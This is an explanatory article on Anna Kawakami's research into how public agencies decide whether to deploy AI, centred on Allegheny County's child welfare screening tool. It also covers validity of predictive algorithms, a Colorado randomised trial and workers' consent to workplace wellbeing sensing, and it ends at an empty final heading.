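# Anna Kawakami on deciding whether to deploy AI in the public sector

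## Anna Kawakami's work and her central question

Anna Kawakami is a researcher in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers and how to design systems that suit them. She studies how government agencies, such as child welfare departments and benefits offices, choose, build and use AI. American agencies have turned to AI tools because they are short of staff and hope to make better, more consistent decisions. Some of these tools have worked poorly, and several agencies have scrapped theirs after investing heavily in them. Kawakami and her co-authors think that many of these projects went wrong before anyone wrote code. They want agencies to first decide whether a proposed tool should exist, and to involve the staff who would use it and the people it would affect in that decision.

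Kawakami earned a degree in computer science at Wellesley College, in Massachusetts, between 2017 and 2021. In September 2021 she began a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University's Human-Computer Interaction Institute, in Pittsburgh, under Ken Holstein and Haiyi Zhu, who have co-written most of her papers since. She spent the summers of 2022 and 2023 as an intern in Microsoft Research's group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, first in Montreal and then in New York. Much of her research centres on the child welfare tool that her mentor in New York, Alexandra Chouldechova, had earlier studied with two of its developers. The CV Kawakami posted in early 2026 listed her PhD as expected in May 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, the White House's science and technology office has consulted her on public-sector AI. In 2025 she, Zhu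 and Holstein wrote a memo for the federation on how a federal centre could help state and local governments buy and use AI.

In *AI Failure Loops in devalued work*, Kawakami (2026) argued that in many workplaces, AI failure is a more immediate problem than the job losses that dominate public debate. Her examples came from school teaching, social work and home health care, where developers who understand little about the job build systems that fall short, and those systems then make the workers' skill even less visible.

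### How the Allegheny Family Screening Tool works

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) in August 2016. The tool is a form of algorithmic decision support, meaning software that gives a person a score or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Here, the person decides whether to screen in a report of possible child maltreatment, which means sending it on for investigation.

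State law requires an immediate investigation of some allegations. The county may investigate or dismiss the others, which made up most referrals in 2017 (11,751 of 15,768), according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). A call screener records the report, identifies the people in the household and generates the score with a click. The screener then makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides.

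The score is calculated from records the county already holds. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the developers' account of the tool's second version, lists child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records, along with the allegation itself. The developers narrowed 451 variables to 126 using LASSO regression, a statistical method that keeps the variables most useful for prediction and gives the others a weight of zero. The county left race out, though it acknowledges that other predictors, such as a criminal record, are correlated with race.

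Nobody can directly observe which children will come to harm, so the developers used a recorded outcome, removal from the home, as a proxy. The model estimates the likelihood that a court will remove the child from the home within two years of the referral. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. After more than two years of use, the developers dropped that outcome in the second version, partly because a custody dispute can produce repeated calls about a child who is in no danger. Repeat reports also over-represented Black children. The third version kept removal as its outcome.

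The tool turns each estimate into a number from 1 to 20, and each number covers five per cent of the children's records. A 20 means the child's estimated risk is among the highest five per cent, but the screener cannot tell from it how likely removal is. If a referral involves several children, the screener sees only the highest score.

Vaithianathan and colleagues report that the model's accuracy, measured by "area under the curve", is about 76 per cent. This means that when a randomly chosen case that ended in removal is paired with one that did not, the model gives the first a higher score about 76 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The figure was 74 per cent for Black children and 77 per cent for other children.

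Only the call screener and the supervisor have access to the score, so it cannot influence how investigators and courts handle a case after it is screened in.

The rule for high scores has changed over the years. Under the first version, the county called the top category a "mandatory screen-in", but supervisors could override it and sent only 61 per cent of these referrals on for investigation. The rule in force in April 2024, as described by Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), applies to scores of 18 to 20 where the household has a child under 16. The screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software selects "screen in" by default, though a supervisor can choose otherwise. A similar default for low scores closes referrals scoring 1 to 12 if every child is at least seven. The county has widened this low-risk rule since 2019, when it covered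 only scores below 11 and children of 12 or over. An undated overview on the county's website, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, states that calls at the top level must be investigated, but the override figures show that practice has been looser.

The county had a real screening problem before it adopted the tool. Its staff screened out 27 per cent of the highest-risk referrals and screened in 48 per cent of the lowest-risk ones. These risk levels come from the model's own ranking, so the figures partly measure disagreement between staff and model. But the outcomes lend the ranking some support. Half of the highest-risk children whom staff did screen in were in foster care within two years, compared with one per cent of the lowest-risk group.

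### Two tools that agencies gave up

Allegheny County was still using its tool in 2024, and defending it. Michigan and Oregon abandoned theirs.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system named MiDAS to detect fraud. The agency stopped using it after realising that it had falsely flagged over 90 per cent of its cases, according to *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024), which cites work by Bao and colleagues. By then the system had been running for more than two years and had affected hundreds of thousands of people.

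Oregon's case is closer to Allegheny's. In June 2022 the Associated Press and other outlets reported that the state was dropping an AI tool that helped officials decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. Kawakami's CV lists those stories under press coverage, but that doesn't show that her research influenced the state's decision.

### The argument in five premises

Kawakami and her co-authors have developed their argument over several papers. It has five premises, and the first four support the fifth, which is a practical demand.

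1. Many public-sector AI tools fail to improve the services they were meant to improve. Michigan's is the plainest case. Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work*, add social service tools that agencies withdrew after a backlash from frontline workers, the employees who deal directly with the public. A list of failures gives no failure rate, however, and some entries are in dispute. The guidebook's authors count the AFST among the troubled tools, citing research and journalism that found it worsened bias against Black and disabled people. The county answers with a study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, in which the gap between Black and white children's screen-in rates, among the highest-risk referrals, shrank from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Two of that study's three authors helped to build the tool, but evaluators from Stanford University also found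 that the overall screening gap had narrowed.

2. The failures often begin in problem formulation, the early choice of what problem a tool should address and what it should predict. The AFST estimates the chance of removal over two years. Call screeners, as Kawakami and colleagues point out, have the training and the legal duty to judge whether a child is in immediate danger. A more accurate model of removal would leave that mismatch where it is. Other ideas fail at the start because no agency holds the data that would make them work, a difficulty that Amanda Coston, Kawakami and others examined in a 2023 paper on validity, the degree to which a tool measures or predicts what its users take it to. Michigan's case fits this premise less neatly. Whatever was wrong with the original idea, an agency that checked a sample of flagged claims in the first months would probably have caught the errors.

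3. Early choices are hard to undo once an agency has spent money on them. Teams tend to leave questions about data and technical limits until late in a project, Kawakami and colleagues argue, and by then they have invested in one idea and are reluctant to look at others. The AFST's first version cost $1,185,424, of which $500,000 went on designing the model and $405,424 on evaluating it. The order of events matters as much as the sum. In 2014 the county invited bids for "decision-support tools and predictive analytics" in human services, and only after awarding the contract did it settle, with the developers, on child welfare as the place to start. It had chosen the kind of solution before it chose the problem. Still, hard is not impossible: Oregon and Michigan did withdraw their tools, and Allegheny County changed what its own tool predicts. In each case the public had already lived with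 the earlier choice.

4. Frontline workers and affected people know things that bear on these choices, but they are rarely in the room. The AFST's creators asked social workers for their views only once the model existed, through narrow surveys that checked whether staff had understood a short training, according to Kawakami and colleagues. (What those workers knew is the subject of studies that Kawakami and others published in 2022.) The county did hold six meetings about the project with outsiders. Three early ones were for "key external stakeholders and funders"; the three open to a wider range of community groups came later, to discuss work already under way. Kawakami and colleagues put the absence of workers down to status. Hospitals spent decades on decision aids that doctors simply ignored, and developers learned to consult doctors first. A social worker who ignores a score may fear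 for her job, so developers have had less reason to ask her anything.

5. Agencies therefore need an early deliberation in which "no" is a possible answer. Deliberation means a structured discussion in which people with different roles give reasons for and against a proposal before anyone decides. The *Situate AI Guidebook*, a set of 132 questions with a process for working through them, is the group's attempt to supply one. This step needs more than the other four premises, because a discussion can stop a project only if the people in charge let it. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, accordingly turned to those who hold that power: the agency decision-makers, meaning the directors, managers and developers who can advance, stop or shape a project.

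### "Whether" and "how"

Most published advice on responsible AI is about how to build a tool well. A common example is the model card, a document that describes a model's intended uses, its pitfalls and how its makers evaluated it. A team can fill one in only if it has a model. Kawakami and colleagues observe that most responsible AI toolkits are designed for use after someone has decided to develop the system, so they can prompt only improvements that leave its basic design unchanged.

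The AFST's developers did much careful work of this sort, comparing several statistical methods, checking accuracy separately for Black children and others, and testing the scores against hospital records of injuries. This work helps show how well the tool predicts removal and related harms, but the county could not use it to decide whether a two-year forecast belongs in a decision about a child's safety today, or whether screeners needed a forecast at all. Some workers in Kawakami's studies would have preferred software that helped them interpret the evidence in a particular case. A county that asks only how to make its risk score fairer will never compare the score with that alternative, or with hiring more screeners.

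Before launching the tool, the county commissioned an ethical review from two outside academics, the philosopher Tim Dare and the social welfare scholar Eileen Gambrill. This was the closest it came to the "whether" question. They found the tool ethically appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than the alternatives at the time, and said that declining to use the most accurate measure would also raise ethical problems. The review came late by Kawakami's standard, since the model already existed, and accuracy at predicting removal matters less if removal is the wrong thing to predict. But any early deliberation has to address their point about declining, because an agency that turns a tool down keeps its present way of deciding. In Allegheny County, screeners could not get through all the records in front of them and decided inconsistently.

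The five premises allow an agency to decide in favor of deploying AI. Kawakami and her co-authors see great potential for AI to support workers and improve public services, and they describe the decision as "whether and under what conditions" to go ahead. An agency could approve a tool for one task and refuse it for another, or make approval depend on data it hasn't yet collected.

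## What child welfare workers add to an algorithm's score

Most of Kawakami's evidence that frontline workers have knowledge a tool lacks comes from one office, the intake department that answers Allegheny County's child abuse hotline. She and her co-authors visited it twice in July 2021, when staff had been using the AFST for almost five years. They spoke to nine call screeners and four supervisors and used those conversations in three 2022 papers. Because all three rely on the same small group, they support one another less than three separate studies would.

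### What the score leaves out

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing these 13 people. They sat with screeners through 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes one referral from the visits in which a screener disagreed with what the score implied. A judge had ordered the county to look into a family after one of its children appeared at a juvenile probation hearing. The screener saw a number of earlier referrals and more than 50 uses of public behavioural health services, and predicted a high score before running the tool. The score was 20, the maximum. The screener still wanted to screen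 the referral out, because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. The score may have been a good forecast of removal from the home, but it didn't measure whether an investigation would help, which was what the screener had to decide.

Workers also departed from the score because of facts that were missing from the county's records or wrongly included in them. One screener recalled a high score that seemed to come from counting a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff found no other sign of immediate danger and overrode the score. Screeners also considered who was calling and why, since repeated reports from feuding parents can still raise the score. Workers departed from low scores too. In one case, a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The tool recommended screening out the report,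 but the screener said they would override it because the allegation was serious and someone had reported a similar one before.

These are anecdotes, but they fit an earlier statistical study by Maria De-Arteaga and two co-authors, which found that Allegheny staff reliably overrode erroneous scores. De-Arteaga's group guessed that staff were checking the score against information the model didn't have, and Kawakami and colleagues later observed staff doing this.

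The workers knew much less about the tool than about the families. The county had deliberately told them little about how it worked because it feared they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. So they taught themselves by guessing scores before running the tool, or by leaving a relative out and comparing the results. Some of their conclusions were wrong. They thought that more people on a report meant a higher score, but the model gives the number of children a negative weight. Some still blamed high scores on welfare records, which the county had removed from the model in 2018. A worker who discounts a score for that reason may be correcting an error that doesn't exist. Secrecy also didn't prevent the behaviour the county feared. One participant described being lenient with the allegation types when they might raise the score unfairly.

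Staff sometimes followed scores they disagreed with. An analytics team discussed overrides at monthly meetings, and several workers believed there was an unspoken limit on them. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation, but while being observed, the same person switched from screening out to screening in after seeing a high score. The score was below the mandatory level, yet the screener explained, "I have to recommend it." This is good evidence of pressure, but it is also a reason for caution about the interviews, because people may not notice how much a score sways them.

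The last influence on how much workers relied on the score was that it forecast two years ahead, while they had to decide whether a child was safe now. One screener pointed out that the agency's own involvement raises the risk of removal, since only the agency can remove a child. The developers had chosen the long horizon to complement the workers' short-term view. Some workers accepted the idea but didn't know how to combine the two. Even so, all four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said they used the score when they were unsure or, in one case, short of time. One valued it as a check on their own reaction to a dirty house, which might be a moral judgement more than a sign of danger.

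### Racial gaps with and without the workers

If workers correct the score case by case, the effect should show up across thousands of decisions. Cheng and colleagues looked for it by comparing the staff's decisions with those the county would have made by following the score alone. They used referrals from August 2016 to May 2018 that staff were free to screen in or out. Their hypothetical rule screened in every child with a score of 15 or more and screened out the rest. They chose 15 because the tool labels scores in that range as high risk, and because the rule would have screened in about as many children as staff did.

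In late April 2022, just before the paper came out, the county sent the researchers a new dataset that removed many duplicate child identities and marked active cases more reliably. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran all their analyses on the new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The table gives both sets of screen-in rates.

| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
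|---|---|---|---|
| Original data: staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Original data: score alone | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20 |
| Original data: staff with the score | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| New data: staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| New data: score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| New data: staff with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The main result still holds, but the reason for choosing 15 looks weaker. In the new data the rule would have screened in 58 per cent of children, well above the share that staff screened in, and a rule that investigates more families can produce a wider gap for that reason alone. The rule's disparity is still larger when measured as a ratio. Black children would have been 1.36 times as likely as white children to be investigated under the rule, compared with 1.16 times under the staff's decisions. A cut-off of 15 also gives nearly the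 widest gap of any cut-off from 10 up, though in the original analysis the staff's gap was smaller than the rule's at every one of these cut-offs.

A technical fault gave some families wrong scores until December 2017, and the researchers used corrected scores. The study is therefore a fairly good comparison of two ways of deciding, but it isn't an exact record of workers rejecting the scores they saw.

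Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower gap doesn't prove the decisions were better, since one group of children may be in greater need. They also tried to check accuracy. They counted a screen-in as correct if the child was in foster care within two years or the subject of another report within two months, and a screen-out as correct if neither happened. In the original data, the score alone was correct 51.0 per cent of the time and the staff 46.5 per cent. In the new data, the staff were correct 50.4 per cent of the time and the score alone 48.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. Even a consistent result would have been hard to interpret, because screening decisions affect both outcomes.

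Before anyone analyzed the "score alone" scenario, the county's leaders had said that the tool would never fully automate decisions. Cheng and colleagues quote that assurance and call their scenario hypothetical, but they studied it because critics fear that a future budget cut could make it real. The scenario is also relevant to present practice, because any rule that makes the score's recommendation the default moves the county some way towards deciding by score alone.

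The workers weren't surprised when the researchers showed them the gaps, according to a 2022 GroupLens blog post of the same title by one of the co-authors. Most thought the tool scored families too high for having a long history with public agencies, which Black families more often have. A few said they consciously tried to reduce racial disparities. For most, the reduction was a side effect of reading old records in context and, for example, giving little weight to a prison term from ten years ago.

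These findings can be reconciled with *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, in which Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan credit the tool with narrowing racial gaps. They compare screening before and after the tool arrived, while Cheng's group compares staff who have the tool with the tool by itself. Staff could make fairer decisions with a score than without one and still be fairer than the score. But in the new data, the overall gap barely changed after the tool arrived, going from 7.8 points to 7.1.

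### Ten ideas for a better screen

During the same visits, the researchers asked workers how they would change the tool. For *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) discussed ten design concepts with 12 of the workers, showing seven as sketches and using three as conversation prompts.

All eight workers who saw a version that let them add or remove factors from the calculation expected it to help. It would have let them account for the jailed father and for dead relatives whom the current rules required them to include. But it would also let a worker delete an inconvenient fact, and three asked for safeguards, such as showing the supervisor both the original and the adjusted score. Six of eight workers liked a screen listing what information the tool had and had not used.

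The workers were less enthusiastic about ideas that statisticians might think of first. One sketch showed the score's uncertainty as a probability curve. Most found it unhelpful, and some said they would just read off the peak. They preferred a warning that a case was unusual and why, for instance because no one had named a perpetrator. Another sketch showed the outcomes of similar past cases. Six of nine saw at least some use in it, but one supervisor objected, "I don't care if your neighbor's case is kind of like yours." Others worried that it would entrench old biases. Four of six liked the idea of getting feedback on their own past decisions, but two workers feared that managers would use it for surveillance.

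These opinions are about sketches, since nobody built working versions. The objection to similar cases also applies to the risk score itself, because any statistical risk score depends on comparing families. Kawakami and colleagues doubt that a better interface would achieve much while the model is designed around different outcomes from the ones workers pursue.

Workers' knowledge also depends on experience, which offices with high turnover keep losing. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of hotline screening that Lingwei Cheng co-wrote, found that less experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior workers who had made decisions before the tool arrived. In *Training Towards Critical Use* (2023), Kawakami and others tested whether practice could make up for some of the missing experience. They use the term "critical use" for weighing a prediction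 against knowledge the model lacks. In their online experiment, novices who practised on child maltreatment cases came to disagree with the AI in patterns resembling those of experienced workers.

### A trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies don't show whether children fare better when staff have a score. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested this in a large Colorado county, with a tool from Vaithianathan's team that makes the same kind of forecast as Allegheny's.

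In this county, teams of about five workers discuss each referral until they agree. From November 2020 to March 2022, the software randomly chose which reported households' scores the teams could see. A household's assignment stayed the same if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children. Workers didn't have to look at the score, but they recorded it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

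Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records. Injury-related admissions were 21 per cent lower in the group whose scores were available. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. For comparison, children whom the county placed in foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations worse on the index than other children, a difference about nine times as large. Teams investigated about 30 per cent of referrals overall, and access to the score didn't change that rate, so the gain came from choosing different families to investigate.

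This is stronger evidence than anything from Allegheny about whether a score helps children, but it is still only one trial. The result for the index is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers specified its six components in advance but not how they would combine them. Hospital visits are also a proxy for harm. The study is part of a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who helped develop the AFST. A similar trial elsewhere, by Fitzpatrick and others, lacked the statistical power to detect effects on children.

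If the result holds, it challenges Kawakami's view of problem formulation. The Colorado teams had the kind of forecast that Allegheny workers considered irrelevant, with no explanation of why a given score was high, yet children did better. So a tool can predict something other than what workers are trying to judge and still be useful to them. The trial is also a reason not to measure a tool's value by workers' opinions, since an agency that had asked only the most sceptical Allegheny screeners might have rejected a tool that prevents injuries.

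The trial supports Kawakami on the value of workers' knowledge. Teams with the score didn't investigate more high-scoring children than teams without it. Their notes suggest that they talked more about family structure and what had changed in the home. Grimon and Mills think the workers were judging where an investigation would do some good, much as the Allegheny screener did with the child in custody. The law and practical obstacles ruled out a trial of the score alone, but Grimon and Mills estimate that the score alone would have done worse than the teams, and that forcing investigations above a threshold would not have helped. The Colorado teams also investigated low-scoring Black children less often when they had the score, with no detectable rise in harm. That could explain how a tool with a wide racial gap of its own might narrow the gap in staff decisions, though Black children made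 up less than four per cent of the sample.

Working conditions may explain part of the tool's success in Colorado. Workers there knew what went into the score, trained on examples where they should disregard it, and faced no penalty for ignoring it. In Allegheny, one screener and one supervisor handled each referral. They got little explanation of the score, and someone counted their overrides. Grimon and Mills suspect that the Colorado tool helped partly by sparing workers the search through a family's history. If so, a summary of that history without a prediction might have worked as well. The trial didn't test this, because it only compared having a score with having none.

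### Failure loops

Kawakami extends the argument beyond child welfare in her work on AI failure loops. She and four co-authors reviewed academic and other literature on risk scores in child welfare, AI for home health care, and AI tutoring systems in schools. They argue that society undervalues the skill of workers in these fields, who are mostly women and people of colour.

They identify six failure modes and draw them as a web in which trouble can start at any point. One route through all six might begin with developers who misunderstand what a job takes, put managers' wishes ahead of workers' needs and leave workers out of the design. Nobody corrects the mistake, and a test against the wrong standard makes the tool look sound. The employer then makes staff use it and blames them when it performs poorly. The workers then seem even less skilled, so the next developer has less reason to consult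 them.

Parts of this match what Allegheny workers described. Staff felt pressure to go along with high scores, and some stopped sending feedback because the replies only explained why the score was right. But the review was a study of failure, in fields where its researchers had already worked. It can show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is or that low regard for workers causes it. Showing the cause would take a comparison that included successes and failed tools in high-status jobs such as medicine. The Colorado tool went to social workers, one of the three groups in the review, and its designers had built it around needs the workers expressed.

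## When the use of an algorithm is justified

The Allegheny screeners corrected some of their tool's errors, but an agency also has to judge whether a tool is sound enough before giving it to staff. Kawakami has helped work out two conditions for using such a tool. It should measure or predict what its users think it does, and the people subject to it should be able to refuse it. The validity condition comes from work on courts and child welfare, and the refusal condition comes from studies of office workers.

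### What validity means

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) names three minimum requirements for using a predictive algorithm in serious decisions. The algorithm must be valid, it must be reliable, meaning that its results stay consistent across users and occasions, and it must fit the values of the people concerned, such as fairness and privacy. The researchers put validity first because it is hard to tell whether a model treats people fairly when nobody is sure what it measures.

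Their vocabulary comes from the social sciences. The central idea is construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the concept (the "construct") its designer had in mind. The first five rows of the table cover aspects of it.

| Kind of validity | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The measure looks plausible | Guessing criminality from photographs of faces fails this test |
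| Content | The measure represents the concept well, often in the judgement of experts | Specialists consider whether removal from home is a good stand-in for harm |
| Convergent | The measure agrees with another measure of the same thing | Researchers compare a new measure with an accepted benchmark |
| Discriminant | The measure doesn't pick up some other concept | Tests of social intelligence struggled here because they tracked mental alertness |
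| Predictive | The measure forecasts a related later event | Children with high AFST scores also had a higher risk of hospital visits for injury |
| Internal | Claims hold in the setting of the study; for an algorithm, the inputs have a defensible causal link to the outcome | An earlier finding of neglect is a plausible risk factor for later neglect |
| External | Claims also hold for other people, places and times | A loan model from one country may fail in another |

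A tool can fail because of its target, its data or the population it learned from. The wrong target weakens construct validity. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but they record arrests, and police arrest some groups more often for crimes that all groups commit at similar rates. Hospitals that used medical costs as a proxy for illness underestimated how sick Black patients were. In child welfare, the agency's own decision also changes the outcome. If past investigations brought families help that prevented harm, the records show those children doing well. A model trained on those records will rate similar families as low-risk, and staff who follow it will stop sending them help.

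Poor data can undermine face, internal and external validity. An input with no plausible way of affecting the outcome may correlate with it in the training records by coincidence, and then be useless for predicting it elsewhere. The effect can be indirect, though, as with race, which is an established risk factor for dying of COVID-19, plausibly because it affects access to healthcare.

The population matters for predictive and external validity. An agency learns whether a report leads to a child's removal only if it investigates the report, just as a lender learns about defaults only from the loans it approves. A test on those cases may not show how the model performs on everyone else. The population can also change over time. If a state starts requiring sports coaches to report suspected abuse, the hotline will receive different calls from the ones in its old records.

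### An invented example

Accuracy and fairness checks can both miss an invalid target. A hypothetical county has two groups of 1,000 children, and 100 children in each group are maltreated. The county removes 80 per cent of the maltreated children in group A from their homes but only 40 per cent of those in group B, and it removes no other children. A model that predicted removal perfectly would flag 80 children in group A and 40 in group B. Anyone who read its output as the risk of maltreatment would estimate 8 per cent in group A and 4 per cent in group B, although the true rate is 10 per cent in both. They would overlook 20 maltreated children in group A and 60 in group B.

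Measured against the county's records, this model's error rate is zero in both groups, so a fairness check that compared error rates would not detect a problem. The fault appears only when someone compares the predictions with maltreatment itself, or with something closer to it than removal. Conversely, a model might measure maltreatment correctly and still be objectionable because it draws on private health records.

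Fairness checks can also mislead when they cover the wrong population. Coston and colleagues cite research on New York City's stop-and-frisk data, which found that error rates could be equal across groups among people the police had stopped but unequal among all city residents.

### What a stronger model could fix

A stronger model helps when the current one makes poor use of its data. It might find patterns that the old one missed, or use written call notes. It would not help in the invented county, because the predictions of removal are already perfect. The removal records also fit a different history, in which maltreatment affected 8 per cent of group A and 4 per cent of group B and the county removed every maltreated child. No algorithm could tell from those records alone which history was true.

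Outside knowledge can partly correct for a flawed proxy. CASMI, Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence, describes a method that corrects a model's predictions when researchers know how the proxy errs. The same researchers devised a way to estimate the errors when they don't, and tried their approach on data from randomised trials in healthcare and employment. In the example, dividing 8 per cent by 0.8 and 4 per cent by 0.4 gives a corrected rate of 10 per cent for both groups. But the county would need evidence for the 0.8 and the 0.4, perhaps from a close study of a random sample of families. It still wouldn't know which 60 children in group B it had overlooked, because a perfect predictor of removal gives them the same score as children who are safe.

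Statisticians can also estimate what would have happened to families without an investigation, or how a model would perform on cases the agency screened out. The usual methods assume that the agency has recorded every factor that influenced both its decision and the outcome. This assumption looks doubtful in Allegheny County, where screeners consider who is calling and why. A model that could read the call notes might recover some of this information. If important factors remain unrecorded, statisticians can often give only a range of possible answers.

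### The comparison with human judgement

People rely on poor proxies too. A screener must judge the danger to a child they have never met from a stranger's account and old records, and may do worse than an imperfect tool. On this view, the fair test is whether staff do better with the tool than they do now, and the Colorado trial suggests they can.

That is the right comparison, but it needs a valid measure of performance. Suppose the invented county graded its staff and its model on how well they predicted removal. The model would get full marks. Staff who recognised more of the maltreated children in group B would lose marks, because the county had not removed those children. Grimon and Mills avoided this problem in Colorado by using hospital visits to evaluate a removal score. Where a trial is impossible, an agency can sometimes use a chance difference, such as which screener answers the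 phone, that affects who gets an investigation but has no other effect on the child.

So an imperfect proxy need not rule a tool out. Coston and colleagues accept that perfect alignment is generally impossible and treat the size of the mismatch as the central question. The injury findings are some evidence that the AFST's proxy is related to harm. But an overall link between scores and injuries wouldn't reveal a gap like the one between groups A and B. Finding that gap would take a separate comparison for each group. A model's error can also affect more cases than a screener's, because it recurs in every referral the model scores, while a screener's blind spot affects only that screener's cases unless colleagues share it.

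### Questions for an agency

Coston and colleagues outline questions for an agency to answer before building anything, with hypothetical answers from child welfare. The agency first describes the decision and what would count as a good one. It then imagines an oracle that can answer any question about the future, and writes down what it would ask. In the child welfare example, it would ask whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year.

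The agency next compares that ideal with the outcomes in its records. It can see whether any family is the subject of a repeat call to the hotline, but such a call can happen without any harm. Repeat calls are also more likely for poor families and families of colour, whatever the true risk. The agency can see whether a child is removed only after an investigation. The agency also asks what evidence connects each input to the ideal outcome, and how the people in the old records differ from those the tool will score.

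The last part covers what the agency expects to gain. In the sample answer, the tool would summarise records that screeners have no time to read and might flag risks that the caller didn't mention. As in Colorado, a plain summary might provide the first benefit without a prediction.

The researchers want managers, developers, frontline workers and community members to discuss the answers together. They suggest publishing the answers and possibly having an independent board review them, as universities do for research on human subjects. This was an outline that they had not yet tried with an agency. They also warn that good answers about validity aren't enough to justify a tool.

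### Sensing stress and mood at work

Employers have become interested in software that infers stress, mood or productivity from emails, calendars, webcams and wearable devices. Researchers call this passive sensing because it collects data without asking workers anything. Its supporters can point out that the staff surveys employers use now suffer from low response rates, careless answers and poor memory.

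Kawakami, Chowdhary and colleagues (2023), in *Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom?*, interviewed 33 people at 12 organisations in the United States, Canada, Britain and India. Eleven helped govern their organisations, for instance in personnel or legal roles, 11 built AI, and 11 were workers whose data such a tool would use. Each looked at four picture stories about imaginary tools that tracked working hours, email interruptions, emotions or suitability for a job. Every story ended happily, which may have made the tools look better, but the interviewers also showed a list of possible harms to anyone who couldn't think of one. The interviews are therefore better evidence of which harms are possible than of how common they would be.

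Participants did see benefits. A manager could use overtime figures to argue for another member of staff, and senior leaders could look for causes of stress across the company. One worker, from a culture where people felt ashamed to raise such problems with a manager, thought the app might start the conversation. Another had worked through typhoid and believed a warning could have prevented their burnout.

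The harms they foresaw often began with a manager, who might reward long hours without asking what the person did in them, or see a heavy workload in the app and withhold a project from someone who wanted it. Workers might start being more careful about what they wrote to colleagues. An app might also advise someone to go home on time when they were staying late because of trouble at home.

Some of these are validity faults. Hours at a computer are a weak proxy for strain, and the participants didn't agree on what wellbeing at work is. But other harms would remain even if the sensors worked perfectly. A manager who knew exactly how stressed an employee was could hold the stress against them when deciding promotions, so validity alone can't justify such a tool.

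Where the law was unclear, some people in governance roles expected companies to judge a tool by whether it felt "creepy", a standard that can shift when the leadership changes. Kawakami and colleagues recommend that employers discuss with workers which idea of wellbeing to pursue, and whether technology is the right remedy, before deciding to design anything. They also want each worker to choose whether, when and with whom to share their data.

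### Can employees refuse?

Such a choice means little if saying no is risky. In *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023), including Kawakami, asked 15 people about this problem in six small sessions. Participants included managers, AI builders and people with experience of union organising. The researchers described an imaginary app, Amellio, that would collect data from a work computer and a wearable sensor and give workers insights about their wellbeing. Using it would be optional, but managers would encourage it.

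The discussions used five conditions for consent that Planned Parenthood, an American sexual health organisation, developed for sexual relationships.

- Freely given: nobody pressures or manipulates the person. Participants pointed out that an employer controls a worker's pay and, in the United States, often their health insurance. They wanted no penalty for refusing, and one thought managers shouldn't know who had signed up.
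- Reversible: the person can withdraw at any time. Participants complained that services rarely mention an agreement again once they have it. They suggested regular reviews and a right to have data erased on leaving the job.
- Informed: the person understands what they are agreeing to. One participant with union experience said that people wrongly believe HIPAA, the American health privacy law, binds their employer. Others wanted evidence that the app worked.
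- Enthusiastic: the person actively wants it. Some thought this was unnecessary, since they often trade data for a useful service without any enthusiasm.
- Specific: agreeing to one thing doesn't mean agreeing to another. Participants liked choosing which data to share, but those who had built AI doubted that a system could always work with pieces missing.

The researchers also showed sketches of three remedies, and participants found problems with each. A clearer consent screen still made it seem that employees were expected to agree. A meeting with the manager and a developer would expose anyone who had concerns. A law on employee health data would depend on companies obeying it. Participants wanted oversight from outside the company and a benefit in proportion to the data they gave up. One participant rejected the idea of an employer knowing about their health, and suggested that the employer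 give staff money to spend on their health as they liked. Chowdhary and colleagues leave open whether meaningful consent to this technology is possible.

The participants were all white or Asian and highly educated, and most worked in technology. A warehouse worker with fewer job options would probably find it harder to refuse, so the study may understate the pressure.

Both studies concern employers in general, but public agencies are employers too, and the findings apply most directly to their staff. An Allegheny screener who felt pressure not to override a score was in much the same position as a worker whose manager "encourages" them to use an app.

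Families are in a different position because a child welfare agency could hardly let parents opt out of screening. The most dangerous parents would have the most reason to do so. The protections that carry over are those that don't depend on each person's agreement, such as outside oversight, clear information about the data and a way to challenge its misuse. Refusal would have to be collective, with affected people able to oppose a tool before the agency commits to it.

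### Letting people help design the measure

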